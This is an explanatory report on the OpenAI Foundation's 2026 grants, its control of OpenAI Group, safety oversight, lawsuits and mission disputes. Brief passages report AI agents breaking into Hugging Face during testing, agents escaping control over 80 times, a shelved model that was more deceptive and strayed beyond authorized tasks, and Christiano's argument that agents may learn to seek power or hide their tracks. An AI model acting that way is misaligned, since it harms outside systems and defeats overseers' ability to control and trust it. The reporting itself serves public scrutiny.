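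These company grants are easy to mistake for the Foundation's because they cover biosecurity, jobs and model safety. Counting them as the Foundation's would make its resilience program look more transparent than it is, since the company has named recipients in these areas and the Foundation mostly has not.

### Has the Foundation met the pledge?

Two Chinese sites, IT之家 and TMTPost (*OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构*, 2026), also reported that the Foundation had approved $1 billion in commitments and had paid out several hundred million dollars of that by early December 2026. Both gave these figures alongside details of the Foundation's tax filing. But that filing covers its finances at the end of 2025, so the 2026 figures probably came from the Foundation itself.

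If approved grants count, the Foundation met its target more than three months before the pledge year ends on 24 March 2027. In eight months, it approved about 24 times as much as it awarded in all of 2025, with a small staff and, apparently, no executive director. The $1 billion total is a round number, so the exact amount approved could be slightly lower.

If only payments count, the Foundation had not yet met the pledge in December. To be on pace for $1 billion by March, it would have had to pay about $700 million by December. "Several hundred million" could mean that much but probably means less. Funders often pay for long research projects in installments and stop if the work goes badly, so slow payment isn't a fault in itself, but recipients can't spend approved money until they receive it.

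The next table compares the $1 billion with the sums announced for each program, on the assumption that the $1 billion includes the whole jobs budget.

| What is public | Amount | Programs |
|---|---|---|
| The sum and all recipients | $177 million | People-First AI Fund, Common Health Coalition, SecureBio |
| The sum and some recipients | $225 million | Alzheimer's, Public Data for Health |
| The sum only | $363 million | Jobs, the rest of AI resilience |
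| Neither | $235 million | Cities, farmers, voice and anything unannounced |

On that assumption, the announced sums fall $235 million short of the $1 billion. The cities partnership could account for up to $50 million of the gap, and the farming and voice programs for some of the rest. The gap may also be slightly smaller because the Foundation described several sums as "more than" a round number.

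The approved total may not include the $250 million for jobs, however, since a grant commitment normally has a recipient and the Foundation had named none for that money. If so, the unexplained part grows to about $485 million, nearly half of the pledge. The Foundation would then have approved hundreds of millions of dollars in grants without announcing them, which is possible because it has been slow to publish its resilience grants.

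Whichever figure is right, complete recipient lists are public for less than a fifth of the $1 billion. That isn't evidence that the money is missing, since new funders often announce grants months after approving them, and some biosecurity and cybersecurity projects have good reasons to keep details private. But the public mostly has to take the Foundation's word that it has reached $1 billion.

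In the same announcements, life sciences and AI resilience together account for about $355 million, or 1.4 percent of the Foundation's $25 billion commitment. Zaremba calls the economic effects of AI "part of the broader AI resilience agenda", although they have their own program. If the Foundation later counted that program's budget as resilience spending, the share would rise to 2.4 percent without any new grants.

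The Foundation's tax return for 2026 should fill most of these gaps, because a charity must list the US organizations to which it gave more than $5,000 during the year. The Foundation will probably sign that return in late 2027.

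## Does the Foundation control OpenAI?

The Foundation legally controls OpenAI Group, the company that builds the models. It chooses all of the company's directors, and a committee of the Foundation's board can stop the company from releasing a model. It is harder to establish whether the Foundation uses these powers independently, because nine of its eleven directors also sit on the company's board.

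### How a minority owner appoints the whole board

The Foundation appoints directors through its Class N stock, not its 26 percent stake. Microsoft, the employees and the other investors could not appoint a director even if they all agreed on one.

It is less clear whether only the Foundation can remove directors. The California Attorney General's memorandum gives the Foundation the "sole power and authority" to appoint directors, but only "the power and authority" to remove them. The Delaware Department of Justice makes the same distinction. Without the word "sole," other shareholders may also be able to vote a director out. If they can, the Foundation would still choose the replacement, but investors could threaten to remove a director who kept voting against their interests.

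The company also needs the Foundation's written approval for certain actions, including changing its stated mission or governance guidelines, selling the company or its material assets, issuing more Class N stock, and weakening that stock's rights. It generally needs approval to create any other shares that vote on directors, but it may authorize more Class B shares and use them to pay for acquisitions. Class B shares probably carry some vote on directors, since this exception would otherwise be unnecessary, but the vote may apply only to removals or only if the Foundation gives up its Class N stock.

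These approval rights protect the structure but don't let the Foundation run the business. OpenAI Group's board can raise money, set prices, and hire or fire the chief executive without the Foundation's approval. If the Foundation disagrees with an ordinary business decision, its main remedy is to replace the directors who made it.

Investors also have influence. Under Delaware's general corporate law, mergers and most changes to a company's certificate of incorporation need a shareholder vote, so investors may be able to block some changes that the Foundation wants. They can also decline to put in more money, which matters to a company that raised $122 billion in one round. In November 2023 the nonprofit's board used its legal power to dismiss Altman, but he was soon back in his job.

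The Foundation's board can also give up control by parting with the Class N stock. Delaware's statement of no objection requires the same 21 days' notice of a change of control as California's memorandum, according to Not For Private Gain. The notice gives the two states time to go to court, but they cannot veto the change themselves. The group has asked OpenAI to confirm that the Class N rights would survive a stock market listing.

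### What California and Delaware required

Bonta's office set out its terms in the memorandum, and Jennings's office attached nearly identical terms to its statement. The table lists the main terms and the limits of each.

| Subject | What OpenAI agreed to | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and security decisions | Company directors may consider only the mission | OpenAI has not published its definition of a safety or security issue |
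| Safety and Security Committee | It can require safeguards or halt a release, even when the company's risk thresholds would allow it | The contract behind its approval right is not public |
| Committee chair | Sits only on the Foundation's board, but may attend all company board meetings and gets the directors' information | No vote on the company's board |
| Separate directors | Within a year, at least two Foundation directors, including the chair, must be off the company's board | The number never has to rise above two |
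| Independent directors | They must form a majority of the company's board | The company's board decides who is independent |
| Reporting | A public report every year, and regular meetings with the attorneys general | The memorandum does not list what the report must contain |
| Major changes | 21 days' notice | Notice only, not permission |

The rule on safety decisions differs most from ordinary company law. For example, if delaying a model by a month would cost OpenAI $2 billion in sales but slightly reduce the chance of a serious accident, its directors would have to ignore the lost sales when deciding whether to delay. The directors of most public benefit corporations could weigh those sales against the lower risk.

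Much therefore depends on what counts as a safety decision. Releasing a model that can help with cyberattacks clearly counts. Cutting the monitoring budget, or starting a training run before a new test environment is ready, could be treated as an ordinary business decision, which would allow the directors to consider financial interests. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to publish the contract language that separates safety decisions from business ones, which would also show how far the committee's powers extend.

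The Safety and Security Committee gets its authority from a resolution that the nonprofit's board passed on 15 September 2024. The California Attorney General required a contract that also gives it "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. Its remit covers "model development and deployment", so it can review how OpenAI trains and tests a model before release. The memorandum explicitly grants a power to halt only for releases, but the committee can require other safeguards earlier. This matters because a model can do damage during testing, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026.

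Either side can take a dispute over the memorandum to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and neither can end the agreement alone. The memorandum contains no schedule of fines, so a judge would have to decide the penalty for a breach. Both states promised not to object as long as OpenAI keeps to the conditions, and both reserved the right to go to court, as *The end of OpenAI’s nonprofit era* points out. The most drastic remedy, undoing the recapitalization, has become less realistic as investors have bought new shares worth well over $100 billion.

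Members of the public can't enforce the memorandum because only OpenAI and the attorney general are parties to it. They also can't sue over the company's public benefit duty, because only stockholders with a large enough stake can enforce it. No Delaware public benefit corporation has been held liable for failing its public mission, according to a summary of *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General*. In practice, enforcement falls to the two attorneys general.

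In September 2026, Not For Private Gain checked OpenAI's record on 20 terms. It rated five as met and presumed that OpenAI was meeting another eight, mostly because it saw no sign of a breach. It rated one as partly met and could not yet judge three. It rated the remaining three "potentially noncompliant": the mission-only rule on safety, the resources the company must give the Foundation, and the independence of the company's directors. Because the group opposed the restructuring, its not finding a definite breach counts in OpenAI's favor, but many of the documents it would need to find one are private.

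### Nine people on both boards

The next table lists the Foundation's directors after Paul Christiano's appointment in September 2026. The information on business ties comes from Not For Private Gain, which compiled it before he joined.

| Foundation director | On the company's board? | Business tie to OpenAI or its market |
|---|---|---|
| Bret Taylor, chair of both boards | Yes | Runs Sierra, which builds chatbots with OpenAI's models |
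| Sam Altman | Yes | OpenAI's chief executive; has invested in OpenAI partners and suppliers |
| Adam D'Angelo | Yes | Runs Quora, whose Poe platform is a major OpenAI customer |
| Adebayo Ogunlesi | Yes | His firm, Global Infrastructure Partners, is a partner in a $30 billion AI data-center fund |
| David Vélez | Yes | Runs Nubank, an OpenAI customer |
| Robin Vince | Yes | Runs BNY, an OpenAI customer |
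| Sue Desmond-Hellmann | Yes | None listed |
| Paul Nakasone | Yes | None listed |
| Nicole Seligman | Yes | None listed |
| Zico Kolter | No, observer | None listed |
| Paul Christiano | No, observer | Not assessed |

All nine of the company's directors also sit on the Foundation's eleven-member board, which decides whether to replace them. If that board decides by simple majority, its other two members, Kolter and Christiano, would need the votes of four company directors to replace one.

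Christiano's appointment came seven weeks before the deadline for a second separate director. It satisfies Delaware's requirement for two Foundation directors who don't serve on the company's board. California requires "at least one current NFP director" besides the committee chair to serve only on the nonprofit's board. Christiano counts if "current" means anyone on the board when the deadline arrives. If it means someone who was already a director in October 2025, one of the existing members should have left the company's board, and none had by the September assessment. The first reading is more natural in a rule about what must be true a year later, but the second would have reduced the overlap between the two boards.

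Whether most of the company's directors are independent is also open to dispute. Altman is the only one who works for OpenAI, so eight of the nine are independent if employment is the test. If every tie in the table disqualifies a director, only three are independent. The memorandum's test is whether a director has a relationship or interest that "could compromise their judgment", and the company's board applies that test to its own members. A bank's chief executive probably won't change a vote on model safety because the bank buys software from OpenAI. The board's decisions more directly affect the interests of directors who run AI companies or finance data centers.

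Robert Weissman of Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, told The Philadelphia Inquirer in October 2025 that the Foundation's control was "illusory", because there was no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the for-profit. The dismissal of Altman in 2023 is a counterexample, although its quick reversal also supports Weissman's argument. His objection applies more strongly to the present board. A director who approves a risky plan at the company is unlikely to overrule it later at the Foundation, because that would mean admitting a mistake.

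OpenAI did not respond when reporters asked how it would protect the Foundation's independence, according to CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025). Its general answer, given by Taylor in public statements and in court, is that both organizations have the same mission. On safety this is a fair reply, because directors must put the mission first on either board. Overlap between the boards also gives the Foundation's directors detailed knowledge of the company that a separate board might struggle to get.

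The reply is weaker on matters other than safety, where company directors must also consider shareholders' returns. When the Foundation asks the company for free computing power, or sells shares to it, the same nine people have duties to both sides. The memorandum addresses this conflict by requiring annual training on their duties, but the company's own chief compliance officer and outside lawyers provide that training.

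The committee has a similar problem. Until Christiano joined, Kolter was the only Foundation director who wasn't also on the company's board, so every other committee member sat on both boards. The members work part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation has any staff to help them oversee the company. The Foundation could get that help by using its right to borrow the company's employees.

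Taylor's court testimony in May 2026 added to the group's concern. When a lawyer asked whether the nonprofit had staff for AI safety research, he said the company is the part of OpenAI that "does AI research and ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". The question was only about research staff, and he also testified that the nonprofit's board controlled both organizations. But his answer left out the committee that oversees the company's safety practices, even though the two states had required that committee to remain part of the nonprofit.

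### Christiano's appointment

Christiano joined the Foundation's board and its Safety and Security Committee on 9 September 2026. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains models on people's judgments of their answers. He then founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies how to keep advanced AI in line with human interests. As an observer on OpenAI Group's board, he can question the company's directors but cannot vote.

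Christiano (2026) published his own view of the risks the same day, in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*. He wrote that AI progress could soon lead to a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control, meaning people could no longer correct or stop the systems they had built. He did not think the AI industry, including OpenAI, was "currently on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level". He put the risk at 4 percent over the next year and 15 percent over three years, and described these numbers as subjective beliefs, not the output of a model.

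He argues that AI systems may soon be able to do AI research by themselves. Each improvement would then make the automated researchers better or more numerous, and progress could speed up until it produced systems far more capable than people. He also argues that because developers train agents to earn as much reward as possible, an agent may learn to seek power or hide its tracks if that raises its score. He thinks recent incidents show that this danger is more than theoretical. Fast progress would make it worse, because developers would have less time to notice and fix the problem.

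Christiano wrote that his joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices in particular, and he asked the public to judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". By that standard, his appointment is only a modest point in the Foundation's favor. A board looking for an agreeable member would not have chosen someone who says openly that OpenAI's current path is too dangerous. But he has only one of eleven votes, and outsiders can't yet see how he uses it.

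His government job creates a conflict of interest. He is a senior technical adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US agency that tests advanced models, including for abilities that affect national security. He could help the government assess OpenAI or its competitors while serving on OpenAI's controlling board. The OpenAI Foundation wrote in a footnote to its announcement that, in his government role, he would recuse himself from all model evaluations and everything related to OpenAI.

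The recusal is broad enough to stop him from grading OpenAI's models or those of its rivals, but it can't erase what he may already know about rivals' models from earlier government work. It also has a downside for the public, because the agency can't use one of the field's best-known safety researchers for the testing that is central to its job.

### What the committee did in 2026

The best evidence that the committee has used its powers comes from Kolter's testimony in the Musk trial in May 2026. He said it had formally requested twice that a model be delayed, and had caused other delays by asking for more information before its final review. He also said the company had not pushed back. By his account, which Not For Private Gain quotes from the transcript, the committee does not approve everything. But the quoted passages do not identify the models or give the reasons for the delays. The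 committee has had its authority since 2024, so it may have made one or both of the formal requests before the recapitalization.

In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. On 27 June, staff had linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that stopping it "was not required". After an internal server crashed on 4 July, OpenAI fixed it and resumed cyber evaluations three days later. The mission-only rule covers safety decisions like these. OpenAI has said the committee would oversee its investigation of the incident. Not For Private Gain could not find out whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier warnings, or how the committee responded.

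The committee may have known nothing until after the attack. In that case, its members did not ignore a warning, but a committee with power over model development went weeks without hearing about a serious failure in that work. If the members knew and agreed to continue, they judged badly. Either way, the power to halt releases was not enough, because the damage came from models that OpenAI had not released.

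In August, OpenAI paused a significant number of training and testing jobs for its next model, Astra, because it thought the model might have a critical level of cyber capability. It restarted its largest training run on 28 August and released Astra in September.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for deciding when a model is safe to release, left out the safeguards for critical models because the company intended to add them before any model reached that level. Not For Private Gain says that OpenAI classified Astra as critical without adding them and was improvising its precautions. OpenAI had promised in August to update the framework, but it had not changed since April 2025, so it did not mention the committee's power to block a release that the framework allowed.

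The committee could have stopped Astra, so its members must have approved the release or at least decided not to block it. They may have had good reasons, such as strong test results or new restrictions on who could use the model. But the Foundation has not explained the decision in its announcements, so outsiders can't tell how carefully the members considered it.

OpenAI then shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorized tasks. This is the clearest case in 2026 of OpenAI giving up a planned release for safety reasons.

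The decision is weaker evidence of the Foundation's control. Jain's explanation concerned the company's own standards and does not establish whether the committee asked for the decision. The company may have acted partly because it expected the committee to object, in which case the committee's power to halt releases worked without being used. It may also have acted because releasing a deceptive model three months after the Hugging Face attack would have been bad for business. A public record of the committee's decisions would help distinguish these explanations.

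### California's lawsuit

In the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), Bonta said the concessions he had secured in the 2025 terms ensured that "safety will be prioritized". A little over a year later, on 16 November 2026, he sued the Foundation and OpenAI Group over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents.

The suit does not appear to rely on the memorandum. The introduction to the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* does not mention the memorandum, the mission-only rule or the committee. The suit's two claims, both under general state law, are that OpenAI broke the Unfair Competition Law by misleading people about its safety practices, and that its unsafe testing is a public nuisance, meaning a harm to rights the whole community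 shares. Bonta could still use the memorandum as evidence, and nothing in it prevents him from suing on other grounds.

He had practical reasons to choose these claims. To prove a breach of the mission-only rule, he would have to show what the directors were thinking when they made a decision. For the consumer claim, he can compare OpenAI's public promises with its conduct. The Unfair Competition Law also provides for civil penalties, which the memorandum does not. But with these claims, the court may never have to decide whether the Foundation properly supervised the company.

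Bonta wants court orders to end the practices, repayment of money wrongly obtained, surrender of any profits from the violations, and a penalty of $2,500 per violation from each defendant, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). OpenAI admitted to his investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 cases. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the Foundation and the company could each owe up to $200,000. If it instead counted a million misled users, each could owe up to $2.5 billion. The Foundation would pay its penalty from the same assets that fund its grants.

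The complaint treats the two organizations as one, calling them both "OpenAI." It accuses them of obstructing the investigation by answering subpoenas with blog posts, public information and redacted messages. The memorandum already entitled Bonta's office to quarterly meetings with senior company staff and "timely information" about OpenAI's operations. If his account is right, those meetings did not give the state what it needed to judge a serious incident.

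The complaint also quotes Christiano's warning about irreversible loss of control, attributing it only to "current and former employees". When the state used his words against the Foundation, he had been one of its directors for two months.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit singled out the company for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. He told Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, that OpenAI had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. The comparison with other laboratories is fair, because their models also broke into outside systems in 2026. But it does not address the claim that OpenAI misled people about its own precautions. OpenAI also differs from its main competitors in having a charity's safety committee with the power to stop a release.

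In May, a coalition called EyesOnOpenAI had urged Bonta to go further and reopen the 2025 deal itself, citing evidence from the Musk trial, according to the Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026). None of the remedies that Xinhua lists would change who sits on the Foundation's board or how it appoints the company's directors.

Four days before Bonta sued, Public Citizen and three other nonprofits asked a California court to stop alleged violations by five AI developers. Their suit also names both the Foundation and OpenAI Group. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies on the same consumer law as Bonta's. Its lawyers include Tyler Whitmer, who also signed Not For Private Gain's September assessment. If either suit succeeds, a judge could set rules for how OpenAI tests its models, a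 power the Foundation's committee already has.

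## Why had critics accused OpenAI of leaving its mission?

Years before the Foundation pledged $1 billion, critics were accusing OpenAI of abandoning its mission. They said its leaders had turned a charity's property into private wealth, put speed ahead of safety, stopped sharing the technology, and reduced the nonprofit to a shell. The evidence is much stronger for some of these charges than for others.

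### Private profit from a charity's property

In April 2025 a group of nonprofits, labor leaders and foundations made the fullest legal case in a *Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) to Bonta. They argued that under California law, a charity holds everything it owns in trust for its charitable purpose. In 2019 OpenAI moved its staff, research and computing resources out of the nonprofit and into the for-profit arm. Microsoft later invested $10 billion and, according to the petitioners, could take up to 75 percent of profits until it had recovered that money. They expected the nonprofit to receive nothing for years, and then no more than 2 percent for the foreseeable future.

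OpenAI replied in May, in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), that the nonprofit had been paid fairly. In return for the assets, the nonprofit got a capped stake in the for-profit arm, at a price based on an independent valuation. It also had a claim to profits above the caps. OpenAI said it gave employees a share of the profits because it could not otherwise hire the people it needed. It compared itself to Mozilla, a nonprofit that controls the company behind the Firefox browser.

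OpenAI did not include the valuation in its letter, so readers can't check the price. The Mozilla example shows that a charity may run a business, but the Mozilla Foundation owns its company outright and doesn't share the profits with outside investors. The petitioners also weakened their own case by conceding that the 2019 structure was "technically acceptable" because the nonprofit's board controlled the for-profit arm. Their claim that OpenAI had already misused the assets therefore depends mostly on whether that control was real, while the later dispute over the 26 percent stake is about price.

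### Safety and speed

The best evidence that safety had become a lower priority at OpenAI came from people who worked on it. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder, and Jan Leike, a leading safety researcher, left in 2024, and The Decoder reports that they warned that the company focused too much on growth at the expense of safety. Both had seen how OpenAI divided its staff and computing power, so their warnings are good evidence of its priorities, though they don't show that any particular model was unsafe.

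The petitioners also cited a former director's account that the board had dismissed Altman in November 2023 partly because he was dishonest about safety processes. But a law firm that OpenAI's board hired to review the dismissal concluded in March 2024 that the cause was a loss of trust between Altman and the directors, not concerns about product safety or the pace of development. The two accounts overlap, since directors who think a chief executive misleads them about safety have also lost trust in him.

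OpenAI told Bonta that it had led the industry in safety practices since its founding, and pointed to its alignment research and its red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. It had already argued for speed in its Charter, a 2018 statement of principles, where it wrote that it had to be at the cutting edge to influence how AGI turned out, because "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient".

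OpenAI also promised in its Charter that if a safety-conscious project that shared its values came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. This "stop-and-assist" promise is the clearest sign that the mission was never simply to build AGI before anyone else. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to confirm that it still stood by the promise and to describe how it had prepared to keep it.

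### Openness

OpenAI became less open. Its 2015 certificate committed it to "seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable", and OpenAI later deleted that clause. The petitioners called the deletion illegal. They argued that a charity must use donations for the purpose it stated when it received them, so OpenAI could not use early donations, or technology built with them, for a mission without the clause.

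The petitioners also admitted that there is "reason for concern about open source AI". Once a developer publishes a model, it can't take the model back from someone who uses it to plan a cyberattack. A board that cared only about safety might also have dropped the open-source clause. The petitioners thought OpenAI's motive was profit, but the deletion alone doesn't prove that. The clause was also weak, because "seek to" and "when applicable" left the board a lot of discretion.

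OpenAI did not discuss the clause in its reply. It said in general terms that nobody had diverted its charitable assets, and that free access to ChatGPT, which then had more than 500 million users, spread the benefits of AI widely. Free access doesn't let outside researchers examine or change a model. In August 2025 OpenAI released two models that anyone can download, known as gpt-oss, but it kept its most advanced models closed.

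### The nonprofit as a shell

After 2019 the nonprofit's spending fell sharply and it had almost no staff, so its main job was to control the company. Critics said it failed at that job in November 2023, when the directors dismissed Altman and then had to reinstate him. The petitioners said people with money at stake had overturned the decision and forced out the directors most committed to the mission.

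OpenAI called this an "outrageous claim" and said virtually all its employees had supported Altman because they believed in the mission. Employees can believe in a mission and also have shares to protect, so their support doesn't show which mattered more. OpenAI also said the nonprofit had emerged stronger. It added five independent directors within months, tightened its conflict-of-interest policy and set up a whistleblower hotline. Microsoft, which had gained a nonvoting observer's seat on the board, gave it up in July 2024.

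Brian Mittendorf, the accounting professor, cautioned Beaty that tax forms are a poor guide to what OpenAI does for its mission. If the nonprofit's main work is to govern a company, a small budget and a low grant total don't show that it is idle. In its 2024 tax return, OpenAI listed the company's products and safety research among the nonprofit's own accomplishments, reasoning that the nonprofit controls the company.

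When OpenAI created the Nonprofit Commission in April 2025, Fortune (2025) wrote that it marked the end of an era. The nonprofit had once been responsible for developing AGI safely, but now seemed likely to help other charities use OpenAI's technology. This description was fair at the time because OpenAI planned to end nonprofit control. The two attorneys general then insisted that the nonprofit keep control, so "shell" is too strong a word for the present Foundation.

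However, the Foundation does not fully control OpenAI Group's board. According to Not For Private Gain's reading of the company's filings, shareholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. When the recapitalization closed, the other shareholders owned 74 percent, so they could have reached two thirds without the Foundation if the holders of about nine tenths of those shares had voted together.

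### How the wording of the mission changed

The accusation returned to the news in early 2026 after Alnoor Ebrahim, a professor of management at Tufts University, noticed that OpenAI's latest tax return no longer said that it wanted AI to benefit humanity "safely". The table shows that edit alongside OpenAI's other statements of its purpose. The tax wording comes from *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026), which compares every return from 2016 to 2024. Not For Private Gain (2025) dates the amended certificate to 23 April 2020.

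| Date | Document | Wording added or removed | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2015 | Nonprofit's certificate | Fund AI research, development and distribution; seek to open-source technology | Binding |
| December 2015 | Public announcement | Benefit "humanity as a whole", with no need to make a financial return | None by itself |
| 2016–2017 | Tax returns | Same goal, plus safe AI, benefits spread widely and evenly, and plans shared openly | The IRS can consider it |
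| 2018 | Charter | Ensure that AGI benefits "all of humanity"; adds stop-and-assist | Statement of principles |
| 2018–2019 | Tax returns | Remove the sentence about sharing plans openly | The IRS can consider it |
| April 2020 | Nonprofit's amended certificate | Adopts the AGI mission; removes open-sourcing | Binding |
| 2020 | Tax return | Removes "as a whole" after "humanity" | The IRS can consider it |
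| 2021 | Tax return | OpenAI will build general-purpose AI itself, instead of helping the world build safe AI | The IRS can consider it |
| 2022–2023 | Tax returns | Add "safely" before "benefits humanity" | The IRS can consider it |
| 2024 | Tax return | Keeps only the AGI mission; removes safety, financial return and the spread of benefits | The IRS can consider it |
| October 2025 | OpenAI Group's certificate | Same mission as the nonprofit's; only the mission counts in safety decisions | Binding |

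Ebrahim took the 2024 edit, which removed "safely", as a signal that OpenAI now ranked profit above the safety of its products. According to Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, Ebrahim argued that it would be hard to hold either board accountable for safety without the word. Gioino wrote that "safely" had been in every earlier filing, but Willison found it only in the returns for 2022 and 2023, although the returns before 2022 all mentioned "safe" AI.

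The edit changed less than the headlines suggested. A nonprofit's legal purpose is in its certificate. OpenAI's certificate had contained the AGI mission since 2020, and the new line on the tax return repeats it almost word for word. The same return still describes general-purpose AI "that safely benefits humanity" a page later, in its account of the year's work. WGMD's *DE Attorney General Kathy Jennings Completes Review of OpenAI Recapitalization* reproduces a statement in which Jennings's office also describes the nonprofit's mission as including the safe development and distribution of AGI.

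Ebrahim also overstates the point about accountability. The California Attorney General's agreement requires safety decisions to be based only on the mission, and that rule is more useful to a regulator than the word "safely" on a tax form. Still, OpenAI signed the return three weeks after the recapitalization and could easily have kept the word.

The return also dropped a phrase that got less attention. Until the 2023 return, OpenAI told the IRS that it was "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", though by then it had been raising money from profit-seeking investors for more than four years. The new line is therefore more accurate, but it omits the founders' main public reason for choosing a nonprofit.

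Gioino quotes OpenAI's explanation that its "words and approach changed to serve the same goal". This is fair for the move from "digital intelligence" to AGI, which made the goal more specific. It is less convincing for open-sourcing, because OpenAI removed a commitment from a binding document without replacing it with anything similar.

The company must publish the Charter as the principles it will follow, but its certificate of incorporation does not include the stop-and-assist promise. Not For Private Gain says the promise would have to be in the certificate to bind the company legally.

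### What the accusers asked for

The critics agreed more about what was wrong than about what to do. Public Citizen, a consumer group, made the most drastic request. In January 2024, seven weeks after Altman's return, it asked Bonta to investigate whether he should seek to dissolve the nonprofit (Public Citizen, 2024). Dissolution would have sent the nonprofit's assets to another charity or to government.

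The April 2025 petitioners wanted a similar result without a dissolution. The petitioners, from the network of California nonprofits that campaigns as EyesOnOpenAI, asked Bonta to sue to halt the restructuring, establish the full value of the charity's assets, and move those assets to one or more independent nonprofits. They wanted California to follow its approach from the 1990s, when it required nonprofit health providers that became for-profit companies to fund independent foundations.

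OpenAI answered that those cases rested on a statute about health facilities. It also said the petitioners were attacking a plan that nobody was considering, since the nonprofit would stay in control. That was true when OpenAI wrote its letter on 15 May, but the petitioners had correctly described the December 2024 proposal, which OpenAI's board had dropped only ten days before the letter.

In an April 2025 open letter from Not For Private Gain, former employees and legal experts urged both attorneys general to keep the nonprofit in control and to make OpenAI explain how the restructuring would serve its purpose. They did not want to break up OpenAI or take away its assets. They argued that no sum of money could advance the mission as much as control over a leading AI company.

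The critics largely got the control they asked for, with limits. After OpenAI's reversal in May, Not For Private Gain objected that a public benefit corporation's directors would not have to put the mission first. The attorneys general then required them to do so, but only in safety and security decisions. The group later regretted that the rule did not cover other areas where profit and the mission might conflict, such as lobbying.

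A group of former employees also filed a brief supporting Musk in his lawsuit, because they feared that OpenAI was about to give up nonprofit control, which they called a "fundamental safeguard". OpenAI quoted that phrase in its letter to Bonta as praise for the 2019 structure.

In December 2024, Encode, an AI policy group founded by young activists, also backed Musk's request for a court order to stop the restructuring. In August 2025, the Midas Project, a small watchdog group, organized an open letter asking OpenAI to disclose the terms of its deal and say whether the mission would still come before profit.

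### OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics

OpenAI suspected that Musk was behind some of this opposition. It told Bonta that powerful detractors, including Musk, had "sponsored a false narrative about OpenAI to advance their own commercial interests". In 2025 its lawyers used Musk's lawsuit to subpoena several nonprofit critics, including Encode and The Midas Project, for documents about their funding and contacts.

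Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, made his subpoena public that October. He said a sheriff's deputy had brought it to his home, and that OpenAI wanted his private messages with California legislators, students and former OpenAI employees. He denied that Musk funded Encode. Tyler Johnston of The Midas Project described a similarly broad demand. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode had joined the case on Musk's side, so it was reasonable to ask who paid for its work.

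The subpoenas' question about money was relevant to a lawsuit brought by a competitor. Their demand for messages with legislators was much less relevant, and small groups can't easily afford lawyers to fight such a demand. Whatever OpenAI's lawyers hoped to find, the subpoenas weakened its claim to welcome outside scrutiny.

### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk's case was the only one of these challenges to reach a trial. He sued in federal court in California on 5 August 2024, and two claims went to the jury. One was breach of charitable trust, the claim that OpenAI had taken money for a charitable purpose and used it for something else. The other was unjust enrichment, which means keeping a benefit that in fairness belongs to someone else. He accused OpenAI, Altman and Brockman of both, and Microsoft of helping with the breach.

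Musk had given OpenAI $38 million, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit* puts the figure at about $44 million.

In March 2025, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to block the restructuring while Musk's lawsuit was awaiting trial. A month later, Bonta's office denied Musk relator status, which would have let him sue on the state's behalf. He could then pursue only his own claims as a donor.

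OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss the case, and later to decide it without a trial, arguing that Musk had sued too late. She refused both times, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). Claims for breach of charitable trust have a three-year limit, so Musk's claim was in time only if the period began on or after 5 August 2021. OpenAI pointed out that his direct donations had stopped in 2017 and the for-profit arm dated from 2019. Musk said the breach was not complete, or that he did not know of it, until Microsoft's 2023 investment, which he claimed had removed the profit caps. OpenAI did not formally replace the caps until October 2025. The judge left the disputed facts to the jury.

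The trial opened in late April 2026 and lasted three weeks. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, told jurors that "you can't steal a charity". He granted that the nonprofit still owned about a quarter of the company, but compared the arrangement to a museum gift shop that takes over the museum and sells the Picassos. He questioned Brockman about a journal entry from OpenAI's early days, in which Brockman wrote that it would be "morally bankrupt" to start a for-profit and cut Musk out. Molo also spent hours on Altman's 2023 dismissal, to cast doubt on Altman's honesty and commitment to the mission.

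The journal entry is damaging, but it is as much about how Musk was treated as about how the charity was treated. Altman and Brockman testified that Musk had demanded control of the company. They said that when they refused, he stopped funding OpenAI and tried to fold it into his car company, Tesla. Musk said he left after his co-founders decided to start a for-profit and would not give him a fair share of it. Because he negotiated for a share of a for-profit, his testimony is weak support for the view that any for-profit would betray the mission.

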